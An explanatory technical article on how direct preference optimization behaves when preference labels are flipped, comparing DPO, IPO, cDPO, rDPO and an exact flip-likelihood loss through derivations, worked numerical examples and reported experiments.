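# Bounded and Divergence-Based Versions of Direct Preference Optimization

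## How direct preference optimization learns from comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses to the same prompt. People, or another model in their place, mark the better response in each pair, and training raises its probability relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score responses as the annotators would, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

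DPO took some months to catch on. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, dates its uptake to the fall of 2023, when researchers had worked out suitable data and settings and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 appeared. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) still describes DPO as especially popular among methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. However, wrong labels in those comparisons can harm training. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that over 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, is inconsistent. The bounded and divergence-based versions of DPO change the loss so that a wrong label does less damage.

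### From a comparison to a margin

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, the labeled winner y_w and the labeled loser y_l. DPO assumes that such labels arise according to the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the probability that an annotator prefers the first response to the second is

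P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference in reward counts, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. The model also leaves room for honest upsets: a response that trails by 2 still wins 12% of the time, without anybody having made a mistake.

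DPO also needs a reference model, written π_ref. This is the language model as it stood before preference training, normally after a round of supervised training on good example responses. RLHF looks for a model π that earns a high reward without straying far from π_ref, which means maximizing

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero only when the two agree. The constant β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

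π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What is left is the margin:

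g = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

In words, g is β times the difference between the trained model's gain in log-probability over the reference model on the labeled winner and its gain on the labeled loser. The fitted probability σ(g) is the probability the model gives to the observed label. Suppose the reference model assigns the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −42, and training moves these to −38 and −45. The gains are +2 and −3, so with β = 0.1, a common setting, g is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5 and σ(g) is 0.62. Training starts from the reference model, so every pair begins at g = 0 and σ(g) = 0.5, whichever response is more likely under the reference model.

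The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(g), and training minimizes its average over the dataset. The loss is 0.69 at g = 0, falls to 0.13 at g = 2 and rises to 2.13 at g = −2. The size of its slope, σ(−g), is the gradient weight, which measures how strongly a pair pushes its own margin up. This weight is close to 0 when g is well above zero, where the model's preference already matches the label, and approaches 1 as g falls far below zero.

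Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. This result mainly concerns pairs the model already fits, where the unweighted version keeps updating the model at full strength while DPO's updates shrink. On pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label, both make updates of about equal strength, so the result is not an argument against shrinking the updates there too.

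Lambert points out that because the loss depends only on g, the model can lower it even while the winner's probability falls, as long as the loser's falls faster. The winner's probability did drift down in a training run of the Olmo 1B model. Any replacement loss that is a function of g alone has the same problem.

### What minimizing the loss fits

Imagine that many annotators label the same pair and a share p of them prefers the first response. The model gives that response the probability q = σ(g). The average loss over these annotators is

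−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy of the labels, H(p), depends only on how divided the annotators are, so training cannot change it. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore means minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the labels to the model's probabilities, which is smallest when q = p. Fujisawa and colleagues write the whole DPO objective in this form.

When p = 0.8, the entropy is 0.50, which is also the expected loss of a model that predicts 0.8. A model that predicts 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69, an excess of 0.19. A model that predicts 0.99 has an expected loss of 0.93, an excess of 0.43, even though it favors the right response and the model at 0.5 favors neither. The divergence is large when a model is nearly certain and even a minority of labels disagree, so wrong labels can have a large effect. In real datasets a pair often has only one label,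 so the averaging happens across similar pairs, through the parameters they share.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence appears in both the RLHF objective and the DPO loss, but it measures different things. In the RLHF objective, it compares the trained model with the reference model over all possible responses to a prompt, and it keeps the trained model close to the reference. In the DPO loss, it measures the misfit between the labels and the fitted probabilities σ(g). Losses designed to withstand wrong labels change this measure of misfit. Hölder-DPO, for example, uses the Hölder family of divergences instead.

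Much of the literature on "DPO with other divergences" is about the other job. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived f-DPO, which swaps the penalty for departing from the reference model. Let u be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for a response. The f-DPO loss is

−log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l)),

where f is the function that defines the chosen divergence and f′ is its derivative. The usual penalty has f′(u) = log u + 1; the ones cancel and plain DPO comes back. If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence taken in the opposite direction, f′(u) = −1/u. Doubling a response's probability relative to the reference model then adds 0.5 to f′ and halving it subtracts 1, whereas the logarithm moves by 0.69 either way.

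Wang and colleagues wanted the model's responses to be more varied. On Anthropic's dataset, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the usual penalty gave an alignment accuracy of 67.2% and an entropy (a measure of variety) of 12.25. Reversing the penalty's direction raised entropy to 13.01 but lowered accuracy to 54.3%. This change does little about mislabeling, because the loss keeps its outer −log σ and so still makes a Kullback-Leibler fit to the dataset's labels, including the wrong ones.

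### Flipped labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard random-flip model of label noise. With probability ε, the flip rate, the preferred and rejected responses of a pair swap places; ε is below one half and is the same for every pair. If annotators truly prefer a response with probability p, the dataset shows that preference with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

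Suppose the favored response wins a comparison with probability p = 0.9, and each label is flipped at random with probability ε = 0.2. The favored response then wins with probability 0.74 in the dataset, and a model that fits the data perfectly learns a margin of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Random flips shrink the distance from one half by the factor 1 − 2ε, here from 0.40 to 0.24, but leave the favorite unchanged. With unlimited data and an exact fit, they would only weaken the preferences that DPO learns. When data is limited, a large network can also fit individual labels, and a flipped label then reverses the learned preference for that pair.

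The same arithmetic shows a problem that every robust loss has to address. An observed share of 0.74 could mean p = 0.9 with a fifth of the labels flipped, or p = 0.74 with none flipped, and more labels on that pair will not separate the two cases. The flip rate has to come from outside information or a further assumption. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that it is known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

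Using a single ε for every pair is a simplification, because annotators are more likely to err when two responses are similar. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this about their own noise model in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip depend on the pair and estimates it with a logistic regression on the pair's features. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who picks which labels to flip, so the harm depends on which pairs are flipped as well as how many.

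### Influence, bounded and redescending

The influence function measures how flipped pairs affect a trained model. It comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data is bad. Let θ* be the parameters that best fit clean data, and θ*(ε) the best fit when a share ε of the data is flipped. The influence function is the rate at which θ*(ε) changes as ε rises from zero. To first order, flipping 1% of the data shifts the parameters by 0.01 times the influence function.

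At θ*, the average gradient on the clean data is zero. Mixing in a small share of flipped pairs adds their gradient, and the parameters shift until the total is zero again. This shift is proportional to the average gradient of the flipped pairs at θ*, rescaled by the curvature of the clean loss. Each pair's gradient is its gradient weight times a direction in parameter space that raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other, so the loss function affects the shift through the gradient weight.

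This measure is a first-order approximation near ε = 0, so it is a rough guide to datasets in which a fifth of the labels may be wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues also assume positive curvature in every direction, which is a strong assumption for a large neural network. The measure is still the clearest way to see how losses differ on the pairs where the model's preference most contradicts the label. The table gives the gradient weight of three losses as the margin falls.

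| Loss | g = 2 | g = 0 | g = −2 | g = −5 | g = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, (g − 1)² | −2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| DPO, −log σ(g) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^g) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

The squared loss has an unbounded gradient weight, which keeps growing as a label becomes less plausible under the model. DPO's gradient weight never exceeds 1, but its loss is unbounded, reaching 10 at g = −10 and continuing to climb as g falls further. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, and it is redescending, meaning that its gradient weight falls back to zero as the label becomes less plausible. Bounding the loss is the stronger condition, because a loss that rises smoothly toward a ceiling has to flatten out, so its gradient weight has to fade, while a bounded gradient weight can stay at its limit. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO's gradient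 weight does not fade, so a flipped pair keeps a fixed, nonzero influence however implausible it becomes.

Redescending losses discount some correct labels along with the flipped ones. The gradient weight depends on g, which doesn't show why the model disagrees with a label, so a correct label that the model has yet to learn gets the same discount as a flipped label with the same g. Training can still succeed because every pair begins at g = 0, where the sigmoid loss has its largest gradient, so no pair starts out discounted. The correct labels then have to separate the margins of correct and flipped pairs during training, which they can do only while they outnumber the flipped labels among similar pairs.

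Two more properties of a loss matter when labels are flipped. A loss is symmetric if loss(g) + loss(−g) is the same constant for every g, as with the sigmoid loss, whose two values always sum to 1. A loss is calibrated if its best fit recovers the true preference probability and not only which response is preferred. DPO's loss is calibrated, by the Kullback-Leibler argument above, but not symmetric. Nishimori and colleagues note that no symmetric loss is calibrated, so training with one recovers which response is preferred but not how strongly.

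## Plain DPO: what a reversed label does to the gradient

Training moves the model's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The slope of log σ(g) is σ(−g), so for one preference pair the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇ loss = −β · σ(−g) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

The reference model is fixed, so its terms drop out of the gradient. The bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the labeled winner and lowers that of the labeled loser, and σ(−g) is the gradient weight. Flipping the label swaps the two responses, which reverses the bracket and turns g into −g. The pair then pushes the model in the wrong direction, with weight σ(g) instead of σ(−g). These two weights add up to 1, so if the model favors the better response strongly enough that the correct label would have a weight of 0.05, the flipped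 label has a weight of 0.95.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so a pair with a reversed label can do harm without making the worse response more likely, as long as the better response's log-probability falls faster.

### A thousand pairs, 200 of them flipped

Take 1,000 pairs, 200 of them with flipped labels, and suppose the model holds a margin of 3 in favor of the truly better response in every pair. The 800 clean pairs have g = 3 and a weight of 0.047 each, about 38 in total. The 200 flipped pairs have g = −3 and a weight of 0.953 each, about 191 in total. The flips are a fifth of the dataset and carry about 83% of the total weight. Their share depends on how far the model has already learned the true preferences:

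| Margin for the better response | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Flips' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 97% |

Flipped labels dominate the gradient in this sense only as a group. A flipped pair's weight starts at 0.5 and can at most double. The flipped pairs' share of the gradient grows mainly because the clean pairs' weights shrink toward zero as the model learns them. A flipped pair's weight is bounded but not redescending, so it stays near 1 no matter how far the loss rises above its value here, 3.05.

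Real margins separate flipped pairs from unflipped ones less cleanly than the example does. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) scored how likely each pair was to be flipped by comparing its margin with the running average. With 20% of the labels deliberately flipped, a flipped pair scored higher than an unflipped one only about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ranked the pairs of a summarization dataset by their DPO loss, and flipped pairs made up only about 34% of the top fifth, which they would fill completely in the example. The 83% is therefore idealized, since many flipped pairs in practice have margins near zero.

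### IPO's squared loss

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write it as (g − 1/2)², which gives a gradient weight of 1 − 2g. The weight on a flipped pair keeps growing as the model disagrees more with the label, from 7 at g = −3 to 21 at g = −10.

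However, IPO also pulls margins back once they pass 1/2. In the example, the clean pairs at g = 3 have a weight of −5, so they too push the margin down. If a fifth of the labels were flipped and all the pairs shared one margin, it would settle at 0.3 instead of 0.5, and a flipped pair would have a weight of only 1.6. The very large weights arise only if the model strongly prefers the response the label rejects, which IPO's low target makes less likely. This may be why IPO does not always do worse than DPO on flipped labels. When Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, IPO lost less than DPO on two of three datasets with Llama-2-7B.

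### Where random flips move the optimum

As the previous section showed, an exact fit to randomly flipped labels reproduces the share of labels that favor a response after the flips. Liang and colleagues prove this for DPO in their Theorem 3.2. For a true preference probability P and a flip rate ε below one half, they write the fitted probability as

P + (1 − 2P)ε.

In the example, suppose the better response would always win without labeling errors, so that P = 1. With no flipped labels there is no finite optimum, because the weight σ(−g) never reaches zero and the margin keeps growing. With 20% of the labels flipped, the optimal probability falls from 1 to 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39. The optimal margin would be 2.20 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.41 at 40%.

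The weights also lead to a margin of 1.39. At that margin the clean pairs' total push up equals the flipped pairs' total push down, so the flips hold exactly half of the weight in that row of the table. Above 1.39 the flips' push is larger and the margin falls, while below it the margin rises. Further training on these labels would therefore lower the margin of the model that is now at 3, though never below 1.39.

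Random label flips distort the clearest preferences most. At a flip rate of 20%, the fitted probability moves by 0.2 for a 100–0 preference, by 0.04 for a 60–40 preference and not at all for a 50–50 one.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran simulations with true margins that follow a linear formula. With normally distributed features, random flips mainly distorted the scale of DPO's fitted preferences. Their direction became noisier but stayed unbiased. At 20% flips the relative error of the fit was 0.56, compared with 0.16 on correct labels. When the features were skewed and the flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality, DPO's fit missed the true direction by about 24 degrees at 20% flips and 58 degrees at 40%, compared with 9 degrees for a fit on correct labels.

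### Why a large model memorizes single pairs

The optimum of 1.39 holds if all the pairs share one margin. A language model with billions of parameters can lower the loss by giving each pair its own margin. With every margin at 1.39, the average loss in the example is 0.50, and the flipped pairs account for 0.32 of that. A model that memorized all 1,000 labels, including the wrong ones, would bring the average close to zero. At a margin of 1.39, a flipped pair has four times the weight of a clean one, and its weight stays above zero until the model has fitted the wrong label completely.

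The reference model only weakly limits this. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes departures from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. In the paper's experiments, a larger β still kept the trained model closer to its reference, but the loss does not directly measure what happens to other responses.

Outside DPO, *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models that learned arithmetic from data containing some wrong sums. Early in training they gave the correct answer even to problems whose labels were wrong, and only later memorized the wrong answers. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) found the same order in small neural networks. With 20% of the labels corrupted, a network predicted the true label for 96% of the corrupted examples after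 five epochs (passes over the data). After 200 epochs, such networks had memorized 96–98% of the wrong labels. Their accuracy on new data had peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorization began.

This order does not always hold. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models that processed the whole dataset at each step initially fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones, because a wrong label can receive a larger gradient. Memorization also does not always hurt generalization. The arithmetic models in *Reason to Rote* fitted their wrong labels almost perfectly and still reached near-perfect accuracy on new problems.

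The evidence that DPO memorizes flipped labels is mixed. On the summarization dataset, Liang and colleagues found that the losses of clean and flipped pairs grew more alike from the first epoch to the second, as they would if the model were memorizing. With 20% of the labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries, judged by GPT-4, fell from 56.8% after one epoch of DPO to 48.6% after three. But when Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a second epoch of DPO raised its win rate at every flip rate from 0 to 30%. That model was probably still learning the general pattern, since they ran only 621 updates over the two epochs and trained a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA) instead of the whole model.

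### How much flipped labels cost

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), from Google Research, is an early systematic measurement of how label errors affect DPO. To know the correct label of every pair, Gao, Alon and Metzler trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, and grouped them into four pairs. They then labeled the pairs with error rates from 5% to 50% and trained T5-Large on them with DPO. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering users in dialogue. They used the same reward model to compute each trained model's win rate against T5-Large before preference training.

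The experiments used three kinds of label errors: random flips, mistakes that were more likely when two responses had similar scores, and mistakes caused by adding random noise to the scores before comparing them. At equal error rates, all three did about the same harm. Below an error rate of 30%, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong, and fell below 50% only when the labels were pure chance. Neither a larger β nor more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) reduced the damage.

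Later papers often cite the steep end of this curve. Liang and colleagues, for example, write that 10% more noise may reduce DPO's win rate by 30%, but don't mention that this happened only above an error rate of 40%. Gao and colleagues' curve is mostly much flatter between 20% and 40%, the error rates they list for real preference data. It also comes from a model that is small by current standards, and the judge that scored the model's outputs had defined the correct labels.

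Im and Li offer an explanation for why the damage appears only at high flip rates. They analyze a short training run with one-token answers and ask how often the model ranks a new pair correctly. In their theory, the number of pairs needed to keep the ranking accurate grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. That is about 3 times as many pairs as with clean data at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A large dataset with a clear difference between good and bad answers can therefore keep the ranking accurate until the flip rate comes close to one half. The shrinking optimum does not explain this pattern, since the fitted margin of a certain preference falls fastest at low flip rates.

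Im and Li tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions about a model's attitudes, using flip rates from 0 to 50%. They measured how far apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of answer were. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the set with the wider separation (18.3, compared with 5.1). On the other set, it soon began to fall almost linearly. DPO, IPO and a third loss all showed this pattern. An instruction-tuned version of Llama separated the answers better and tolerated more flips.

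Plain DPO's results also vary between datasets when the judge compares whole responses. Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained Mistral-7B on them. Its win rate fell from 69.8% to 65.8% on one dialogue dataset, from 90.6% to 82.7% on another, and from 63.0% to 49.6% on summarization. They suggest that summarization is more sensitive because it is the more objective task. The original labels already contained an unknown number of errors, so the true error rates were probably higher than 40%.

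Luo and colleagues found a steadier decline using a stricter comparison. They compared each model with DPO trained on unflipped labels, with a separate reward model as judge. The win rate was 50.0% without flips and 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Gao and colleagues had compared against a model with no preference training, a weaker baseline that may have hidden small losses.

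In the same runs, DPO's accuracy at picking the better of two responses on clean test pairs stayed between 64.8% and 66.7%. This fits the theory that random label flips weaken preferences without changing their order, but the quality of the model's own responses still fell.

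## cDPO and rDPO: correcting for a known rate of reversed labels

Plain DPO fits the observed labels, so when a fifth of them are flipped it learns a probability of 0.8 where the true probability is 1. If the flip rate ε is known, the direct correction is to maximize the likelihood of the observed labels, accounting for the probability ε that each was flipped. Neither cDPO nor rDPO, the two best-known corrections, maximizes this exact likelihood, and most of their weaknesses result from this difference.

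### The exact likelihood under flips

Putting the model's σ(g) into the earlier formula for randomly flipped labels gives the probability of a label as it appears in the dataset:

P(g) = (1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(g).

The loss is −log P(g), here called the flip likelihood. Because σ(g) lies between 0 and 1, P(g) lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the loss never exceeds −log ε. With ε = 0.2 this upper bound is 1.61, whereas the DPO loss is unbounded above.

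The gradient weight of the flip likelihood is

(1 − 2ε)σ(g)σ(−g) / P(g).

As g falls, σ(g) in the numerator goes to zero while P(g) stays above ε, so the weight goes to zero and the loss is redescending. With ε = 0.2, the weight is 0.30 at g = 0, peaks at 0.33 near g = −0.7, and falls to 0.12 at g = −3.

There is a simple way to read this formula. Flipping 20% of the labels has the same effect as replacing 40% of them with coin tosses, since half of the tosses come out right anyway. The weight above is DPO's weight, σ(−g), multiplied by

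(1 − 2ε)σ(g) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(g)],

which is the model's probability that the label is genuine and not a coin toss. At g = −3 this multiplier is 0.12. At g = 3 it is 0.74.

The flip likelihood is also calibrated if ε is right. By the same argument as for DPO's loss, the average loss is smallest when P(g) equals the share of labels that favor the response. If annotators prefer the response with probability p, that share is ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which equals P(g) only when σ(g) = p. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 200 flipped, the share is 0.8, so the best σ(g) is 1 and the margin keeps growing, as it would on clean labels.

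The drawback is that the flip likelihood is not convex in g and, like any redescending loss, has a very small gradient on a pair with a very negative margin, even if the pair's label is correct.

### cDPO: a bound that smooths the labels

The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives

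−log[(1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g)] ≤ −(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g).

The right-hand side is the loss of conservative DPO, or cDPO. Eric Mitchell, a coauthor of the DPO paper, proposed it in a 2023 note, and Chowdhury and colleagues derive it as this upper bound. It applies label smoothing, an older machine learning technique, by assigning probability 1 − ε to the labeled winner being the preferred response and ε to the labeled loser.

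Since −log σ(−g) equals −log σ(g) + g, the cDPO loss simplifies to

−log σ(g) + εg,

and its gradient weight is σ(−g) − ε. The bound touches the flip likelihood only at g = 0 and loosens quickly on either side. At g = −10, with ε = 0.2, the flip likelihood is 1.61 and cDPO's loss is 8. Jensen's inequality therefore throws away the ceiling on the loss in the region where it would have helped. A pair whose label the model strongly disputes keeps a weight of 0.8, compared with DPO's 1.

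On pairs the model already fits, the weight turns negative once σ(g) passes 1 − ε. Each pair taken alone settles at a margin of 1.39. A group of similar pairs settles lower. In the example 80% of the observed labels favor the better response, and cDPO smooths that share once more:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

DPO would stop at 0.8, below the true value of 1, and cDPO would stop even lower. The random flips have already shrunk the probability toward one half, and smoothing by ε shrinks it again, so cDPO increases the bias instead of correcting it.

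The better argument for smoothing is that it limits how much the model learns from any one label. For a single pair, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, compared the gradient from one smoothed label with the gradient that the true preference probability p would give. Without smoothing, the gradient is right on average but varies with the label drawn. Smoothing of 0.5 removes this variation, but also removes all information about the preference. The expected squared error is smallest when the smoothing equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0 for a certain preference, 0.18 for a 90–10 preference, 0.42 for 70–30 and 0.5 for an even split.

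The randomness here comes from the annotators themselves, not from flipped labels. The formula gives a different amount of smoothing for each pair, whereas cDPO uses one value for the whole dataset. The calculation also treats each pair separately. Averaging over many similar pairs reduces the variance without changing the bias, so a large dataset needs less smoothing than the formula gives.

Nobody knows p for each pair, so Huang and colleagues estimate the smoothing during training. They group pairs by how confident the model's prediction is, then set each group's smoothing to the share of its pairs where the prediction and the label disagree. At the optimum, the model learns a preference of 0.82 when the true preference is 0.9, and 0.68 when it is 0.8, which matches the cDPO figure from the example. In simulated logistic regressions, where they could use the true p, smoothing by the smaller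 of p and 1 − p gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. For two language models of 7 and 15 billion parameters, they describe their results as competitive with a DPO baseline.

### rDPO: an unbiased estimate of the clean loss

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for a loss that is computed on flipped labels but equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean ones. Write ℓ(g) for the DPO loss, −log σ(g). Their robust DPO, or rDPO, uses

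[(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε).

To check that it is unbiased, take a pair whose correct label gives the margin g. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε a flip reverses it, and g and −g trade places. The average is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−g) − εℓ(g)]} / (1 − 2ε).

The terms in ℓ(−g) cancel, leaving ℓ(g) multiplied by [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1 because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. The proof uses no property of the logistic function, so the same correction works for other losses. Chowdhury and colleagues apply it to IPO's squared loss, a hinge loss and the training of reward models for RLHF.

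The rDPO loss also simplifies, to

−log σ(g) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]g,

with gradient weight σ(−g) + ε/(1 − 2ε). cDPO adds a multiple of the margin to the DPO loss and rDPO subtracts one. The table gives the gradient weights for ε = 0.2, and the probability at which each loss settles in the 1,000-pair example.

| Loss | g = 3 | g = 0 | g = −3 | g = −10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
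| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 1.33 | no finite optimum |
| Flip likelihood | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.0001 | no finite optimum |

In the column for g = −3, rDPO pushes harder on a flipped pair than DPO does, 1.29 against 0.95. Its correction works only in the aggregate. With all 1,000 margins at 3, the 800 clean pairs push up with a total weight of 305 and the 200 flipped pairs push down with 257. The difference, 47, equals the push that DPO would get from 1,000 correct labels. On the same data, flipped labels included, DPO pushes the margins down. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, and they rely on flips being the minority.

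rDPO and the flip likelihood agree on where the margin should end up. For any pair, the flip likelihood's weight equals rDPO's weight times

(1 − 2ε)²σ(g)σ(−g) / [P(g)P(−g)],

a factor that is the same for g and −g. It therefore scales a correct pair and its flipped twin equally and leaves the balance between them alone. With ε = 0.2 the factor is 0.36 at g = 0 and 0.09 at a margin of 3 in either direction. The flip likelihood thus counts a pair less the more extreme its margin is, while rDPO counts every pair in full.

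This difference matters once a model can fit individual labels. The rDPO loss on one pair falls without limit as g grows. With ε = 0.2, it is about −3.3 at g = 10 and −10 at g = 30. Suppose a model learns the true preference in all 1,000 pairs, with a margin of 10. The clean pairs have a loss of −3.3, the flipped ones 13.3, and the average is zero. If the model instead memorizes every label, including the wrong ones, the average is −3.3, and larger margins lower it without limit, whereas DPO's loss can never go below zero.

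The proof of unbiasedness still holds, but only for a model fixed before the labels are flipped. It does not cover a model trained on the flipped labels, because that model has adapted to them. The loss is also very noisy. For a pair with margin g, its standard deviation over random flips is g√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε). At a margin of 3, the standard deviation is 2.0 when ε = 0.2 and 7.3 when ε = 0.4, while the mean loss is 0.05.

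### What the theory guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in rDPO's fitted parameters is at most of the order

[1 / (γβ(1 − 2ε))] · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The clean-label version of the bound, at ε = 0, covers DPO itself. Compared with it, flips multiply the error by 1/(1 − 2ε), so rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy. Im and Li found the same factor for plain DPO's ranking of new pairs.

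The guarantee requires strong assumptions. Labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a known ε that is the same for every pair. The log-probabilities must be linear in a fixed set of features, as they would be if training changed only the last layer of a language model. For a full neural network, the bound has an additional term that more data does not remove. The parameters must also stay within a fixed limit, which excludes by assumption the runaway margins described above. The constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted margins. It shrinks exponentially as their range widens, so a larger limit quickly weakens the guarantee.

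Chowdhury and colleagues extend the bound to the quality of the trained model's responses by also assuming that the reference model's responses vary along every feature. The resulting bound on the shortfall in average reward has the same 1/(1 − 2ε) factor. The paper proves no matching result for plain DPO on flipped labels, so the theorem alone does not show that rDPO does better.

If the assumed rate is wrong, rDPO still corrects by the assumed amount. Write s for the share of observed labels that favor a response and ε̂ for the assumed rate. The fitted probability is

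½ + (s − ½)/(1 − 2ε̂).

If the true preference is 70–30 and 20% of labels are flipped, then s = 0.62. Assuming a flip rate of 10% gives an estimated preference of 0.65, assuming the correct 20% gives 0.70, and assuming 30% gives 0.80. Guessing too low leaves part of the bias, and guessing too high exaggerates the preference, but neither changes which response the model favors.

Overestimating the flip rate does more damage when preferences are nearly certain. If s = 0.8 and the assumed rate is 30%, the formula gives an impossible probability of 1.25. The average rDPO loss then falls without limit as the margin grows, even if all pairs share one margin and the model memorizes nothing. The flip likelihood gives the same fitted probability but caps it at 1, and its loss cannot go below −log(1 − ε̂).

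### rDPO's own tests

The first test had GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, write positive film reviews. Each prompt was the first 20 tokens (word pieces) of an IMDb review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Chowdhury and colleagues generated four continuations per prompt and paired them. They dropped pairs whose rewards were within 0.1 of each other, which left 10,000 pairs for training, and flipped 40% of the labels. Because they set the flip rate, they knew the right ε.

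After 1,000 training steps, rDPO's reviews had an average reward of 0.99, equal to DPO trained on clean labels. DPO trained on the flipped labels reached 0.88, and cDPO reached 0.83. DPO's reward also fluctuated, from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400, whereas rDPO's was 0.99 at every checkpoint. cDPO may have done poorly because flipping 40% of labels and then smoothing by 0.4 reduces a preference probability of 1 to 0.52, which leaves almost nothing to learn. Smoothing did help when the researchers applied the same corrections to a reward model and trained with reinforcement learning. The average reward was 0.78 with no correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction.

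Training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or about 1.6 passes over the data. The short run favors rDPO, which should be weakest when the model has time to memorize flipped labels. The task is also simple enough that DPO trained on clean labels comes within 0.01 of the maximum reward.

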